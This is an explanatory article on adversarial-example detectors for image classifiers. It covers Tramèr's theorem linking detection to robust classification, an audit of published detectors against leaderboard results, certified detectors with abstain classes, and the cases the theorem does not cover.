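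The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

### Why the search matters

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can change by up to four levels in either direction, there are up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images to search. A gradient-based search might find an accepted one quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that a closely related task, finding an adversarial input for a network built from standard ReLU units, is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This is a worst-case result, and attackers often succeed in practice.

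The theorem therefore doesn't rule out fast, robust detectors. It implies only that such a detector could be turned into a robust classifier, which might be far too slow to use.

The main dispute is whether even a slow robust classifier would be surprising. People easily recognise slightly altered images, so robust classification must be possible. But the theorem gives an explicit method for building the classifier with no training data beyond what the detector needed, and Tramèr argues that data, not computing power, limits today's classifiers. Training on adversarial images can produce a classifier that resists attack on every CIFAR-10 training image but on far fewer test images. On the other side, researchers have constructed artificial tasks in which robustness does require enormous computation, and nobody has shown that extra computation is useless on real images. Failing the check therefore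 makes a detector suspect but doesn't refute it.

Limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. If every classifier with a given accuracy on normal inputs has a robust error of at least 30% at distance ε, every detector with that accuracy has a robust error of at least 30% at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper gives the second distance as ε/2, which appears to be a slip.) Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved a similar trade-off directly for two-class problems. Whichever inputs the designer chooses to reject, greater robustness reduces performance on normal inputs.

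### The audit of published detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. He needed papers that reported a robust error or matching rates of false positives and missed attacks, since an AUROC alone cannot be converted. From those rates he calculated a minimum for the claimed robust accuracy:

1 − false positive rate − miss rate − ordinary classification error

One CIFAR-10 detector had reported error rates of 20%, 19% and 5% against attacks within a Euclidean distance of 4. These rates add up to 44%, so the results imply that a classifier could reach at least 56% robust accuracy at half that distance. The best classifier at distance 2 achieved 10%.

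Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one available. The table shows five of the 14.

| Detector | Images | Distance ε | Accuracy claimed at ε, at least | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Digits | 4.2, Euclidean | 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 2.7, Euclidean | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | 81% | 59% |
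| Generative classifier | CIFAR-10 | 26/255 per pixel | 80% | 44% |
| Stability under noise | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 66% | 79% |

The excess varies widely. One ImageNet detector is among the twelve because its claimed 7% only slightly exceeds the best classifier's 5%. At the other extreme, the claimed figure for a detector of adversarial handwritten digits was at least 74% at a Euclidean distance of 8.9. This distance is greater than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often just substitute a real example of the wrong class.

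Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. Tramèr treats those results as claims about the worst case, which some designers may not have intended to make.

Passing the check is not evidence that a detector works. The noise test passed it, but the adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced the test's detection rate to zero.

### The comparison with newer classifiers

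Classifiers have improved since the audit. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results from the RobustBench leaderboard for robust classifiers published up to 2024. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 75.28% against perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel and 87.28% against perturbations of up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance. On ImageNet, it is 62.12% at 4/255 per pixel.

Accuracy cannot rise when the attacker may make larger changes, so these figures are also upper limits for the listed classifiers at greater distances. Four of the twelve suspect claims still exceed them:

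- The Mahalanobis detector implies 81% at 10/255.
- The generative classifier implies 80% at 13/255.
- A CIFAR-10 detector by Yin and colleagues implies 90% at a Euclidean distance of 0.85.
- An ImageNet detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel implies 76% at 5/255.

The leaderboard figures can't be used to check most of the others, because they don't cover digits or include enough information about the distances involved. For example, kernel density implies 43% at a distance of 1.35, and a record of 87% at a distance of 0.5 neither confirms that nor rules it out.

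The same figures give a quick test for new detectors. A claim of more than about 75% on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, or more than about 62% on ImageNet at 8/255, implies a classifier that would beat the leaderboard.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

Tramèr also proved the reverse by building a detector from a classifier robust at ε/2. The detector searches within ε/2 of each input and rejects the input if any point there gets a different label. Suppose it accepts an altered input x̂ that is within ε of x and has a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to every point within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x and x̂. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier wasn't robust on x. The proof only works for distance measures that guarantee such a midpoint, such as Euclidean distance and the largest change to any pixel.

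The detector also rejects normal inputs near a class boundary. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier that Bunzel lists labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly but is robust to changes of 8/255 on only 75.28%. A detector built from it for changes of 16/255 would reject about 18% of normal images, the difference between those two figures.

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object that Tramèr's definition does not penalize rejecting an input after even a tiny change. They found a digit detector that rejected only 1.8% of normal images and had a robust accuracy of 75.5% against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. Yet for 99.3% of test images, some change of 0.02 or less triggered a rejection, so an attacker could easily disrupt the service.

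Chen and colleagues therefore also count a rejection as an error if the change to the input is no larger than αε, for a chosen α between 0 and 1. For two classes, they prove that a classifier robust at distance (1 + α)ε/2 is enough to build such a detector for distance ε. Setting α = 0 gives Tramèr's factor of two. With α = 0.5, the classifier must be robust at three quarters of the detector's distance. With α = 1, it must be robust at the full distance, so rejection brings no advantage.

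They also built a fast approximation of the detector. It runs ten gradient steps to look for a different label within a radius of about 1.4/255. They chose this radius so that the detector rejects about 5% of the normal images that the classifier labels correctly. Against their own adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its robust accuracy was 57%, compared with 50% when the same classifier rejected low-confidence inputs. This implies a classifier with 57% robust accuracy at 4/255, which is well below the record, so the claim passes Tramèr's check.

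### Detectors with certified guarantees

A certified detector comes with a mathematical proof for individual images. *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021) trains a network with an extra "abstain" class. For a given image, a verifier tries to prove that the network will give every version altered by at most ε either the true label or "abstain".

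One verification method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values each pixel could take and calculates the resulting range for each unit, layer by layer. These ranges can be too wide. For example, if two units always equal each other and lie between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. An image that the method can't prove safe may therefore still be safe.

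*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to several abstain classes. The table shows the paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, using interval bounds.

| System | Certified distance per pixel | Normal images mislabelled or rejected | Images without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
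| Classifier without rejection | 8/255 | 50.5% | 68.4% |
| One abstain class | 8/255 | 55.6% | 63.6% |
| Several abstain classes | 8/255 | 56.7% | 61.5% |
| Classifier without rejection | 16/255 | 69.0% | 78.1% |
| One abstain class | 16/255 | 66.4% | 67.9% |
| Several abstain classes | 16/255 | 66.3% | 64.6% |

At 8/255, using several abstain classes extends the guarantee to about 7% more of the images, but the network also mislabels or rejects about 6% more of the normal ones. All these systems fail on at least half of normal images, which is a serious drawback despite the guarantee.

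In the last row, the share of images without a guarantee is smaller than the share that are mislabelled or rejected. This is possible only because a normal image that the network rejects can still count as guaranteed. At least 1.7% of normal images must be both rejected and guaranteed. Under Tramèr's definition, these images are errors, so the guarantees here are weaker than his robust accuracy.

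A tighter verifier reduced the share of images without a guarantee at a distance of 8/255 from 61.5% to 57.6%. However, Baharlouei and colleagues also report that an ordinary attack at that distance succeeded on 60.3% of images. An attack cannot succeed on an image that has a guarantee, so the 57.6% and 60.3% figures must come from different networks or different ways of counting.

Tramèr compared the one-class detector with the best certified classifier he knew of. The classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. The detector had 37% and 32% at twice those distances, almost exactly what the theorem predicts. He considers the check less informative here because unlimited computation clearly would help with certification, since a verifier could test every possible image.

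### Attacks outside the theorem

The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches, which replace one block of an image, have no obvious distance of this kind. Applying one patch to the top corner and another to the bottom corner changes two separate blocks, not one block of twice the size. A detector for single patches may therefore give no guarantee about the images that the classifier's search reaches.

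The theorem also assumes the attacker starts from a normal input. It doesn't cover images made from scratch, poisoned reference data, or tests that judge a group of inputs together. Rejection can help much more when the attacker is limited in other ways. Chen and colleagues cite work by Balcan and colleagues on an attacker who alters an input's features within a randomly chosen subspace. Classifiers that must always answer are provably vulnerable to this attacker, but a nearest-neighbour rule with the option to abstain can overcome the attack.

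Robust error also counts every harmful input that exists, even if no attacker could find it. A detector with high robust error could therefore still stop attackers who have little computing power.
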